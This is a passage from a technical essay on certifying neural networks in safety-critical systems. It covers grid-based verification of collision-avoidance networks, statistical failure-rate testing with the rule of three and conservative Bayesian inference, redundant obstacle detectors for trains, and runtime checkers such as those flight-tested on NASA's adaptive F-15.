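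In the sweep, the median share of wrong points was 10 to 100 times lower for VCAS than for HCAS. Puzzlingly, VCAS has the higher share in the final systems, 2.23% against 0.35%. The final figures are averages, so a few inaccurate networks among the nine could explain the difference. Christensen and colleagues note that the VCAS tables vary more in complexity and would gain most from a separate search for each table.

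### Why a poor choice of size costs only memory

The guarantee does not depend on the number of parameters. If a network is too small or training goes badly, the comparison finds more wrong points and the list gets longer, but the combined system still gives the table's advice at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues conclude that even their worst configuration could be certified. They also regard EASA's objective LM-04 as met whatever the architecture, because there is no gap left to bound on the grid.

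Each entry in the VCAS list takes up about 280 bytes, so every additional percentage point of errors adds about 97 MiB. Widening the layers of all nine networks from 100 to 200 nodes would add about 4 MiB, so it would save memory overall if it reduced errors by more than about 0.04 percentage points. A network that was wrong everywhere would put the whole table on the list, which would then need 9.5 GiB. This would be useless but not dangerous, and the developer would notice it before the first flight because the file would not fit.

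The network's size also has little effect on how long the check takes. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) rounded the inputs of two collision-avoidance networks to a grid of 860,672 points. The smaller network had five layers of 50 nodes, and the larger had seven layers of 100 nodes and nearly six times as many parameters.

| Task | Smaller network | Larger network |
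|---|---|---|
| Running the network on all 860,672 points | 0.38 s | 0.87 s |
| Proving one property with the verifier ReluVal | 0.62 s | 171 s |

The two rows cover different sets of inputs. ReluVal checks every real-valued input in a region, while rounding reduces that region to 60 points, which take only 0.002 seconds to check. If the installed system does round its inputs, only those 60 points need to be checked.

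An exhaustive check also avoids the problem of rounding errors in the network's arithmetic, if developers run it on the same software and type of processor that the aircraft will use. A check on a workstation could miss a point where the aircraft's processor rounds differently and gives different advice.

### Is a network necessary at all?

Christensen and colleagues report that their totals are smaller than 4 GiB by almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS, but 4 GiB is the memory needed for the ACAS Xu table, and HCAS and VCAS are much smaller. Their Safety Nets return only the advice, without its scores, so the fair comparison is with a table of advice alone. At one byte per grid point, this table would need 2.05 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS. Both tables are smaller than the Safety Nets, and the HCAS table is smaller than the HCAS networks alone.

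The list is so large because each entry has to include its grid point, which a plain table indicates by the entry's position. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. But the nine possible pieces of advice fit into four bits, and a plain table with four bits per entry would take only 17.4 MiB. The study therefore shows that the guarantee works, but not that a network was necessary for these two tables.

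For the full ACAS Xu tables, Boniol and colleagues found an exact alternative. They compressed five horizontal tables, one for each possible previous piece of advice. Each table has about 90 million grid points and takes up 944 MB. They wrote the grid positions in binary and stored the advice as a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes/no questions about single bits. Branches that would continue in the same way share one stored continuation, which saves a lot of space because neighbouring situations usually have the same advice. The resulting programs take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, or 11.9 MB for all five. Boniol and colleagues checked the generated code against every entry of the tables.

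A developer who uses a decision diagram chooses the order of the questions rather than a parameter count. In one case, a better order reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. A bad order wastes memory but leaves the answers correct, as does a bad choice of network size in a Safety Net.

The diagrams do not store the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to combine when several aircraft are nearby. According to Boniol and colleagues, adding the scores would make the diagrams much larger. A network that learns scores might be better for several aircraft, but the DLR networks have the same limitation as the diagrams because they learned only the best advice. For a single intruder, the diagrams look like the better solution, since they are small, exact and already cover the real tables.

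### What "100% correct" covers

Christensen and colleagues describe their Safety Nets as 100% correct. This is true at the grid points, but aircraft are rarely exactly at one. In HCAS, the grid points for the other aircraft's bearing are 9° apart, so rounding to the nearest one can change the bearing by up to 4.5°. At a distance of 9,000 feet, this shifts the other aircraft's assumed position about 700 feet to the side. For comparison, the ACAS X developers define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

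The original systems interpolate the costs between neighbouring grid points instead of rounding, which can change the advice. Suppose advice A costs 0 at one grid point and 10 at the next, advice B costs 10 and 0, and advice C costs 3 at both. Halfway between them, the interpolated costs are 5, 5 and 3, so the original system would choose C, although C is not the best advice at either point. A system that rounds would choose A or B, and the box check from 2021 would count C as an error. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe this effect as one reason why checking grid points is not enough.

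Rounding to the nearest grid point may still be good enough. Jia and Rinard cite earlier simulations in which it gave effective advice. This evidence covers only the simulated encounters, so it is weaker than the exhaustive check of the grid.

The table itself may also be wrong. Jeannin and colleagues worked out, for two aircraft flying straight, which advice would prevent a collision if the pilot followed it, and compared the results with an ACAS Xa table at all 648.6 billion grid points. With a pilot who reacts after three seconds, different advice would have been safer at 2.3% of the points, or about 15 billion. At the rest, the table's advice was safe or no safer advice existed.

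In one example, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They would have passed each other safely, but the table's advice is to stop climbing. The pilot does so at once, and the aircraft come dangerously close about 20 seconds later. The developers traced this to poor timing estimates in the table and began to improve them. A network that copied this table perfectly would also copy its mistakes. The 2.3% overstates the danger, however, because the analysis assumes that the pilot follows the first piece of advice forever, whereas ACAS X would often correct it.

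Boniol and colleagues found something similar for ACAS Xu when they tested the ten properties from *Reluplex* on the tables. Four of the properties fail for at least one table. Either the tables are wrong in those situations or the properties do not describe what the system should do. A network cannot both satisfy a property and agree with a table that violates it, so somebody has to decide which of the two is the specification.

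HCAS is a small model of the real system. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full range of speeds and distances in the ACAS Xu standard would have about 1.2 billion points for each part, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. Checking them is feasible, since it would take about 20 minutes per part on one processor core at the speed Jia and Rinard measured for their larger network.

The list of exceptions is the greater problem. If the networks were again wrong on 0.35% of points, each part would have 4.2 million exceptions. Even in the compact format, at 21 bytes each, the exceptions for 40 parts would take up about 3.5 GB. A poor choice of network would still affect only memory use, but at full scale it could require more memory than the aircraft has.

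### From grid points to all inputs

If the reference function does not change too quickly, a grid check can support a guarantee for every input. A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on a function's slope. If f has Lipschitz constant L, then

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y|

for any two inputs x and y. Let f be the reference, with constant L, and F the network, with constant K. Suppose that F and f differ by at most e at every grid point, and that no input is further than δ from its nearest grid point g. For any input x,

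|F(x) − f(x)| ≤ |F(x) − F(g)| + |F(g) − f(g)| + |f(g) − f(x)| ≤ e + (K + L)·δ

Between x and g, the network's output changes by at most K·δ and the reference by at most L·δ, and at g the two differ by at most e.

Suppose a network with one input differs from the reference by at most 0.03 at the points of a grid with steps of 0.01. If the slope is at most 2 for the reference and 5 for the network, the error between them changes with a slope of at most 7. Every input is within 0.005 of a grid point, so the error is at most 0.03 + 7 × 0.005 = 0.065 everywhere. With four inputs and the same steps, the centre of each cell is 0.01 from the nearest grid point, and the limit rises to 0.10.

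This limit depends on the network's slope but not on its number of parameters. A developer can calculate an upper bound on the slope by finding the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, then multiplying these factors. The bound is often far above the true slope, and it tends to grow with each added layer unless training keeps it down.

The method does not work directly for the advice in a collision-avoidance table, because the advice jumps from one option to another and a jump has no finite slope. It could work for the scores. If the best score leads the second-best by 0.4 at a grid point, and no score has a slope above 5, the network's advice cannot change within a distance of 0.04. However, Damour and colleagues observed that the costs in the ACAS Xu table rise quickly from 0 to 15,000 when the other aircraft comes within 5,000 feet. The slope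 is therefore steepest where correct advice is most urgent, and the grid would have to be very fine there.

### Certified copies of a predictive controller

Lipschitz limits suit controllers with continuous outputs better. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) uses them to replace a model predictive controller, which is slow but well understood, with a network. At each step, a model predictive controller plans several steps ahead by searching for the sequence of actions that gives the best predicted result without breaking any constraints. It carries out the first action, then plans again. A developer can run this search to find the correct output for any input, but it may take too long on a small processor.

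Alsmeier and colleagues first choose a limit, ε, on the network's error. They then design the predictive controller to stay stable and satisfy its constraints even if disturbances change each of its actions by up to ε. If the network's output never differs from the controller's by more than ε, the network's error counts as one of these disturbances, so the controller's guarantees also hold for the network.

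Their main example is a simulated chemical reactor. The inputs are four concentrations, and the output is the concentration of a chemical in the feed, between 1.0 and 1.5 moles per litre. They set ε to 0.05 and allow an error of at most 0.01 at the grid points. The slope is at most 3.15 for the controller, by their estimate, and at most 3.5 for the network, which they enforce during training by scaling down weights that become too large. The largest permitted distance to a grid point is then

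δ = (0.05 − 0.01)/(3.15 + 3.5) = 0.006

Covering the reactor's permitted states this finely took 6,417,883 points. Running the predictive controller on all of them, at 21 milliseconds each, takes about 37 hours on one processor. The network has three hidden layers, with 32 nodes each and 2,305 parameters in total, and its largest error on these points was 0.0014. In 100 simulated runs it never broke a limit, its largest error was 0.0009, and it was on average 35 times as fast as the original controller.

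The method still works if the first choice of size is poor. Alsmeier and colleagues do not derive their three layers of 32 nodes from any theory. If a network is too small, it misses the error target of 0.01 on the grid, and the developer sees this and tries another. Any network that meets this target and the slope limit is acceptable, whatever its size.

The weakest part of the guarantee is the estimate of the controller's maximum slope. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated it from small differences at 10,000 points, which cannot rule out a steeper slope elsewhere. If the true maximum were 10, the error could reach 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.006 ≈ 0.09, almost twice what the design allows. The theorem also requires that each state and the grid point used for it lie in the same smooth region of the controller, and a fine grid does not guarantee this. The certificate is therefore conditional on both the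 slope estimate and this requirement, although the errors in the simulations were less than one-fiftieth of the limit.

### How the grid grows with the number of inputs

Covering a space of n inputs takes on the order of (R/δ)ⁿ points, where R is the width of the space. Halving δ in the reactor example would multiply the number of points by 16, and running the controller on them would take about 25 days. Steeper slopes also increase the number of points because they require a smaller δ. A second example by Alsmeier and colleagues, a drone that moves only up and down, has two inputs but needed 1.2 million points, partly because its controller and network are about seven times as steep as those for the reactor.

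The table assumes 100 grid values per input and a computer that checks a million points per second, roughly the speed of Jia and Rinard's larger network.

| Inputs | Grid points | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 12 days |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 320 years |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 3 million years |

More processors would help with six inputs, but not with ten. Alsmeier and colleagues want to divide the space into regions with separate slope limits, so that flat regions need fewer points. This could make one or two more inputs feasible, but an image of 30 by 30 pixels in three colours has 2,700 inputs. The aircraft sign detector also lacks a reference function, so no number of grid points would make this check possible.

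## Estimating the failure rate by testing and operating experience

Without a reference function, engineers can run the finished network on new cases and count how often it is wrong. From that count, they can calculate an upper limit on the failure probability using a simple statistical rule. The rule does not involve the number of parameters, so it works equally well for a network whose size the developer found by trial. However, it requires an impractical number of cases at the low failure rates that the higher safety integrity levels demand.

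### The rule of three

Suppose that a network fails with probability p each time it has to act, that these demands are independent, and that they represent the conditions of use. The chance of seeing no failure in n demands is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If n demands pass without a failure, an engineer can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is

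p ≤ 3/n

A failure-rate limit of 10⁻⁴ requires about 30,000 failure-free demands. The test needs about 47,000 demands if one failure occurs and about 63,000 if two occur.

The parameter count does not appear in the calculation because the test covers only one network, which the developer fixed beforehand. For a network with 21,105 parameters, the counting bound required 4.7 billion error-free training examples for the same limit.

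The next table applies the rule to the upper limit of each SIL band.

| SIL | Demands without failure | Hours without failure | Years for a single unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 300 | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 |

Braband and Schäbe quote 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. The SIL 4 figure agrees with the table, but the SIL 1 figure matches the lower limit of its band and is ten times too high for the upper limit, 10⁻⁵ per hour. A hundred units could collect the 300,000 hours needed for the upper limit in about four months, whereas 3 million hours would take them more than three years. Their conclusion that such experience is hard to accumulate is clearly right for SIL 4 but seems too pessimistic for SIL 1.

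### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Aviation authorities commonly require that a catastrophic failure occur no more than once in 10⁹ flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued from such figures that statistical methods cannot quantify the reliability of life-critical software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 about requirements they called "ultra-high".

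Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid this problem. One is to use a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the fall in a program's failure rate as its developers remove faults, but this still requires excessive testing. The other is to run several separately written programs and compare their outputs. The combined failure rate is very low if the programs fail independently, but Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment can justify this assumption at such low rates.

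Their argument was about conventional programs, but it does not depend on what is inside the software, so it applies to networks too. Networks have the advantage that engineers can replay recorded images much faster than real time. The bottleneck is then collecting enough independent cases and finding the correct answer for each.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Many safety functions have targets far less strict than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and a protection system that rarely has to act needs only a limit on its probability of failure per demand. The classic argument rules out testing as the sole evidence for the most critical functions, but testing a SIL 2 function on 300 representative demands is quite practical.

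### Conservative Bayesian inference

If engineers have reasons to trust a system before testing it, they may need fewer test demands. In Bayesian inference, they express this trust as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. With few or no failures, however, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify every detail of it.

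Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask the assessor for only a partial prior, such as "with confidence θ, the failure rate is no higher than ε". From all the distributions that fit this statement, their method, conservative Bayesian inference, selects the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. To support a limit p with no observed failures, the worst case is a system whose rate is ε with probability θ and otherwise just above p. Each failure-free demand makes the second possibility less plausible. The assessor reaches 95% confidence after

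n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε)

demands. For p = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 10⁻⁵, a prior confidence of 90% reduces the requirement from 30,000 demands to about 8,300. A confidence of 50% gives about 33,000, and one of 10% gives 57,000. A weak prior therefore makes the test longer than the rule of three does.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. The distance falls to 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, but rises to 476 million with 10% confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) draws on this method and notes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount.

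A single failure can undo much of this advantage. For a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile, the formula requires 186 million miles if nobody dies. After one death, Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at 3.9 billion miles, about 21 times as many. Under the ordinary calculation, it rises only from 730 million to 1.15 billion. The formula's requirement rises more because the worst-case distribution after a death gives the "good" version of the car a rate of only 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, so even one death is strong evidence for the bad version.

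The method also cannot support any limit below ε, however long the test lasts. For a neural network, the main difficulty is justifying θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on a simple safety subsystem that uses no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Evidence about the network itself is much weaker. A generalisation bound of several per cent cannot support 90% confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁵, and a careful search for the right size does not show that the network's remaining errors are rare.

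### Simulation and rare-event sampling

Simulation can supply more demands than real-world operation. Zhao and colleagues report that Waymo, a developer of driverless cars, had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation by 2020, compared with 20 million on public roads. But failure-free simulated miles put an upper limit only on the failure rate in the simulator. If simulated snow looks different from real snow, for example, that limit may not hold on the road.

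Engineers can learn more from a given number of tests by concentrating on rare, dangerous conditions. Suppose one in 10,000 approaches to a No Entry sign takes place in heavy snow. If the sign detector succeeds in all of 3,000 such approaches, its failure rate in snow is at most 0.001, so snow contributes at most 10⁻⁷ to the overall rate. Random sampling would take 30 million approaches to include 3,000 in snow. The result covers only the conditions the engineers thought of, and they still have to test the rest of the operating domain separately. They must also know how often heavy snow occurs in service.

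Subset sampling estimates the probability of a very rare failure through a series of more likely events. Weijing Shi and colleagues start with a loose definition of failure and tighten it step by step. If each step leaves a tenth of the cases, 12 steps reach a probability of 10⁻¹². Each step needs only a moderate number of samples, while direct testing would take about 10¹³. The method needs a way to generate new cases near the failures already found, which is easy in a simulator but very hard with real photographs.

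### What fleets can show

Once a product is in service, its users supply demands at no extra cost. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how aircraft makers could use this operating experience. An aircraft type may eventually make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights, but tests before certification might provide only 1,000. At certification, the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If no failure occurs in those months, that record gives confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

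This argument relies on prior confidence that the software has no faults, as well as on the test flights. The flights alone are not enough because, by the rule of three, 1,000 flights without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 30 failures in the next 10,000 flights. The argument suits a short program that engineers have verified thoroughly. A trained network almost always has some wrong outputs, so its developer would instead have to argue that they are rare enough for each stage.

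How far driverless cars must drive to show that they are safer than human drivers depends on how common the type of event is. Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had about 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than a human benchmark for the same areas. Such crashes are common enough for a fleet of this size to show a clear difference, but deaths are too rare. At the human rate of 2013, one would expect 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 54% chance of causing none. A record without deaths over that distance would therefore have been weak evidence of a lower fatality rate.

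Fleet data also cover the whole vehicle, with its several sensors, backup systems and remote support, and come from many software versions, so they do not give the failure rate of any one network. Zhao and colleagues warn against supporting safety claims by extrapolating trends, such as the trend in how often a human driver has to take over. Takeovers may become rarer because developers have fixed common, harmless problems, while the rare, dangerous ones remain.

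### Obstacle detection for freight trains

One way to avoid testing for very low rates is to combine several mediocre detectors. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, analyse this approach for freight trains that run without staff at up to 120 kilometres per hour. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. The limit is 10⁻⁷ such failures per hour, the upper limit of the SIL 3 band. They expect even a very well-trained network to miss about 4% of obstacles. If a train encounters an obstacle or poor visibility twice a day, a single network would fail 0.003 times per hour, 33,000 times the limit.

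The first task is to confirm the 4%. Peleska and colleagues calculate that a plain random test needs 367,702 images to estimate it to within 0.001 with 99.9% confidence. They consider this test inadequate because images that look different to a person may all exercise the same part of a network. They therefore divide the possible images into equivalence classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's output changing along the way. The developer calculates these classes from the network's layers, records which of them contain missed obstacles or false alarms, and then tests random images in batches that are each large enough to include every class.

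The example assumes ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which makes 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms, for a total of 330 classes of errors. If the network misses obstacles in 2% of images and raises false alarms in another 2%, each class has a probability of about 0.00012. On average, it takes 52,617 random images for every class to occur at least once, and in simulations, batches of 90,000 images always included every class. Five batches, or 450,000 images, give an upper limit of about 0.021 on the probability of a missed obstacle.

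The test could still have missed a class. Peleska and colleagues simulate this case and conclude that the missed class can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁵. The rule of three gives a similar bound directly, since 3/450,000 is about 0.7 × 10⁻⁵.

These figures show only how large such a test would be. No public collection of real railway obstacles existed, so Peleska and colleagues invented the number of classes and their probabilities. The number of images needed may also depend on the network's size, which it does not in a plain test. If a larger network made the same number of errors but spread them over ten times as many classes, hitting every class would take about 716,000 images on average instead of 53,000.

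Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, describe how to combine the detectors. Each module has two channels with separate cameras. One uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing, or a differently trained network. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. Three such modules work side by side, and the train brakes unless all three agree. An obstacle therefore goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it. If each channel misses 4% independently, a module misses 0.04² = 0.0016, and the whole system fails at a rate of

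(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about 300 times better than the limit. (For a single module, the paper gives a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but its own inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The error does not affect the final result.)

The system's failure rate depends on whether the channels fail independently. Gleirscher and colleagues propose to test independence by identifying the pixels that decided each channel's answer and applying a chi-squared test, a standard check for a statistical connection, to the two sets of pixels. This test can reveal a strong connection, but a very weak one is enough to push the failure rate above the limit. Suppose that all six channels together miss one obstacle in 100,000, perhaps because no training set included that type of obstacle. The system then fails 8 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, eight times the limit. In a test with 450,000 obstacle images, two channels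 would miss about 724 of them together instead of 720, a difference far too small to detect.

Butler and Finelli's objection to separately written programs therefore applies here as well. A better check would be to run all six channels on the same obstacles and count how many all six miss. To meet the limit, these joint misses may occur on at most 1.2 obstacles in a million. Combining detectors makes the limit easier to meet, but showing that they meet it still takes about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint miss.

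### How a test can mislead

The developer should count each approach to a sign as one demand, rather than each image, because near-identical images of one sign are not independent. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) do something similar for a monitor that can stop a driverless car. They count each of the monitor's decisions as a trial, rather than each sensor reading, and concede that even the decisions are only approximately independent.

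They also restrict each estimate to one set of conditions, such as dry city streets by day at 10 to 15 metres per second. Results from a neighbouring speed range do not count. This makes it easier to argue that the sample is representative, but each set then needs enough demands of its own. Braband and Schäbe add that all copies of a trained system must operate in environments similar to the one where it was trained. For example, a detector tested at ten large airports has no test record for a small airport with faded signs.

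Labels can be less reliable than the network is supposed to be. If people mislabel one image in 1,000, a test of 30,000 images contains about 30 wrong labels, while a network at the limit of 10⁻⁴ makes about three errors. Engineers will usually notice when a correct answer counts as a failure, because they investigate failures. They are unlikely to notice a distant sign that both the labeller and the network missed, because it counts as a success. Having a second person check only the failures makes this worse, because it removes wrongly counted failures without finding any of the missed ones.

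Sometimes the correct answer is unknown even after the event. If a monitor stops a car and nothing happens, the stop may have prevented a collision or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts use recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened, but the reconstruction depends on a model of how other road users would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad's statistical method does not account for the resulting uncertainty.

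Logs may also lack detail. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. With the full record, the 95% upper limit on the rate of missed dangers is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. If the log records only four failures of unknown type, a cautious assessor could count all four as missed dangers, which raises the limit to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Counting them this way is safe in the ordinary calculation, but Salako and Muhammad show that in a Bayesian assessment, coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

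Developers can also invalidate a test by adding the cases the network failed to the training data, retraining and running the same test again. A perfect score then shows little, because the network has been trained on some of the test cases. Using fresh test data each time is better, but every further attempt is another chance to pass by luck, as with repeated generalisation bounds.

Even extending a test is risky, because it gives the network a second chance to pass. Suppose an engineer plans 30,000 demands, sees one failure and continues to 47,000 without another. Under this procedure, a network whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.6% probability of passing, rather than 5%. The developer should therefore decide before the test how many failures to allow and when to stop.

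### Evidence after retraining

A network's test record does not automatically apply after retraining, but discarding it entirely may be wasteful if the change is small. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old record an assessor can count towards a new version, given a stated confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. They assume that the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver.

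| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. The old version needed fewer because the assessor also had 90% prior confidence in its design, an assumption not made for the new version.

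*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a car that moves from winter to summer conditions. If we are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper mentions retraining as another such change, but it analyses only a fixed system and leaves software updates to future work.

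It is hard to justify high confidence that a retrained network is no worse than the old one, because a new random seed alone can change many of its answers. A more convincing approach would be to compare the two directly, by running both on the same new demands and having people examine only the cases where the answers differ. If the limit on the old network's failure rate is 10⁻⁴, and in 30,000 new demands the new network is never wrong where the old one was right, the limit for the new network is 2 × 10⁻⁴. The confidence falls to 90%, because either the old network's limit or the one from the comparison may be wrong. This method avoids most of the labelling, but the developer must still collect new demands.

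### Known errors in service

A large enough test will usually find some wrong outputs, and the developer must then decide whether the network may enter service with them. Braband and Schäbe require either that the network classify all the training data correctly or that the developer be able to calculate the error probability well.

An assessor should calculate the risk from a known error under the conditions that trigger it as well as on average, because the error is systematic. Suppose that the sign detector always misses one particular sign, and that only one approach in 100,000 leads to that sign. The average failure probability from this error is 10⁻⁵, but for an aircraft based at the airport with that sign, the detector fails on every approach to the sign.

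Once the error is known, the operator could also exclude that airport from the operating domain, or the maintainer could replace a faded sign. Ashmore links quantified reliability to the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. On this principle, a developer who can remove a known error with little effort should do so even if the network already meets its target.

Retraining a network to remove a known error may introduce unknown ones and weakens the existing test evidence, so another remedy is often better. If the known error is rare, its trigger is well understood and its consequences are minor, keeping the tested network may be safer than replacing it. If the error could kill someone and no restriction or backup prevents that, the network should stay out of service, even if its average failure rate is below the limit.

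## Limiting the harm a wrong output can do

A network that is wrong too often for its safety target can still be part of a safe system if something else stops its dangerous outputs. Engineers can place a simpler component, built to the required SIL by conventional methods, between the network and the equipment. The safety claim then depends mostly on this checker, or runtime monitor. If it examines only the network's outputs, it works the same way whether the network has 20 parameters or 20 million.

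The vancomycin controller shows how much a checker can achieve. Its designers used a verifier to prove that the network never gives an overdose. A few lines of ordinary code could instead calculate the largest permitted dose,

(limit − c)·V/0.774

and cut any larger dose down to it. With the earlier figures, the cap is 646 milligrams. The patient would then have the same protection from overdoses with any network, even an untrained one. The proof is still useful, because it shows that the cap will never have to act. The cap shares the proof's other weaknesses, such as its dependence on the assumed volume.

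### Combining a network with an imperfect checker

Most checkers miss some errors. Suppose that a network is dangerously wrong once in 1,000 demands and that its checker misses one error in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous output gets through with probability

0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

which is the lower limit of the SIL 4 band. But suppose that a tenth of the network's errors also defeat the checker, perhaps because glare blinds both. The checker still catches 99% of the rest, so the probability is

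0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 1.09 × 10⁻⁴

This is 11 times as high and falls in the SIL 3 band. Improving the checker on the other errors hardly helps. Even if it missed only one in 1,000 of them, the result would still be 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. The original checker could bring the result down to 2 × 10⁻⁵ only if shared errors made up no more than about 1% of the total.

As with the obstacle detectors for freight trains, showing by testing that the checker catches enough of the network's errors is as hard as testing the whole system. The checker would have to catch 150 network errors without a miss, which takes about 150,000 demands. That many demands without a system failure would support the 2 × 10⁻⁵ claim directly. A checker therefore saves work only if engineers have another reason to trust it, for example because it uses a different sensor, a map or a law of physics.

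The checker's other drawback is false alarms. If it also blocks one correct output in 100, it raises about ten false alarms for every real error, and operators may respond by widening its limits or switching it off. Ladkin recalls that the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had an automatic braking system from Volvo, its manufacturer. Uber had disabled it in favour of its own system, which braked only a fraction of a second before the collision.

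### Limits, backup controllers and shields

The simplest checker limits how large the network's output can be, as the dose cap does, or how quickly it can change. A rate limit is useful when a wrong command does much harm only if it is sustained, because the limit gives a person or another monitor time to react.

A second design keeps a simple backup controller ready. The network is in control while the system stays within a safe region, and a switch hands control to the backup when the system approaches the edge of that region. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this design, called Simplex, in the 1990s. The switch must act while the backup can still recover. The taxiing aircraft in Pai's example needs 19.8 metres to stop once it is braking. If the monitor and the brakes take half a second to respond, the aircraft covers another 7.7 metres, so the switch must act at least 27.5 metres before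 the sign.

A shield checks each action before the system carries it out. It rules out every possible action that could lead to an unsafe state, and replaces the network's choice if it is one of these. The test can be a barrier function of the kind used in proofs. The shield must also look far enough ahead to intervene while a safe action is still available. For example, a train that needs 120 metres to brake has no safe action left if it is 100 metres from a stop signal.

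Two further designs are detectors of unfamiliar inputs and independent channels. The detectors warn when the network is operating outside the conditions it was trained and tested in. The independent channels do the same task in different ways and trigger a safe response if they disagree. None of the five designs requires knowing the network's adequate size, but each requires other knowledge.

| Design | What engineers must know in advance |
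|---|---|
| Limits on output size and rate | Which outputs are harmless in every permitted situation, and what happens if the output stays at the limit |
| Simplex | From which states the backup can recover, and how to measure the current state reliably |
| Shield | What each action can lead to, and that at least one safe action always remains |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | What counts as familiar, and what to do when an input is not |
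| Independent channels | How often all channels fail together, and which response to a disagreement is safe |

The Safety Nets for collision avoidance needed more than any of these, namely a complete reference table.

### NASA's adaptive F-15

In the 2000s NASA flight-tested limits and a backup controller on a modified F-15 fighter whose neural network kept learning in the air. The network was meant to help the pilot control a damaged aircraft. NASA simulated the damage by freezing one of the two stabilators (the movable tail surfaces that control pitch and roll) or by changing how the canards (small wings near the nose) responded.

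*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes an aircraft in which four redundant flight control computers ran the conventional control laws and the safety monitors. The neural network ran on a separate computer with no redundancy and could only add corrections to the conventional commands. The team assumed that this computer might at any moment send a "hardover", a sudden and sustained command to move a control surface as far as it would go. If that happened, the monitors had to disconnect the network before the aircraft's acceleration changed by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

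The first monitor checked whether the aircraft was within permitted limits for speed, altitude, attitude and acceleration. In a simulated pitch hardover, it checked the right quantity but acted too late. It disconnected the network at 6 g, and the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, it never acted because the sideways acceleration stayed below the limit.

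The team then added a "floating limiter", which checks the network's commands instead of the aircraft's response:

1. The limiter places a window around the current command. Inside the window, the command may change as fast as the network requires.
2. The window slowly drifts after the command.
3. If the command keeps moving in one direction and reaches the edge of the window, the limiter holds it there and tells the network to stop learning.
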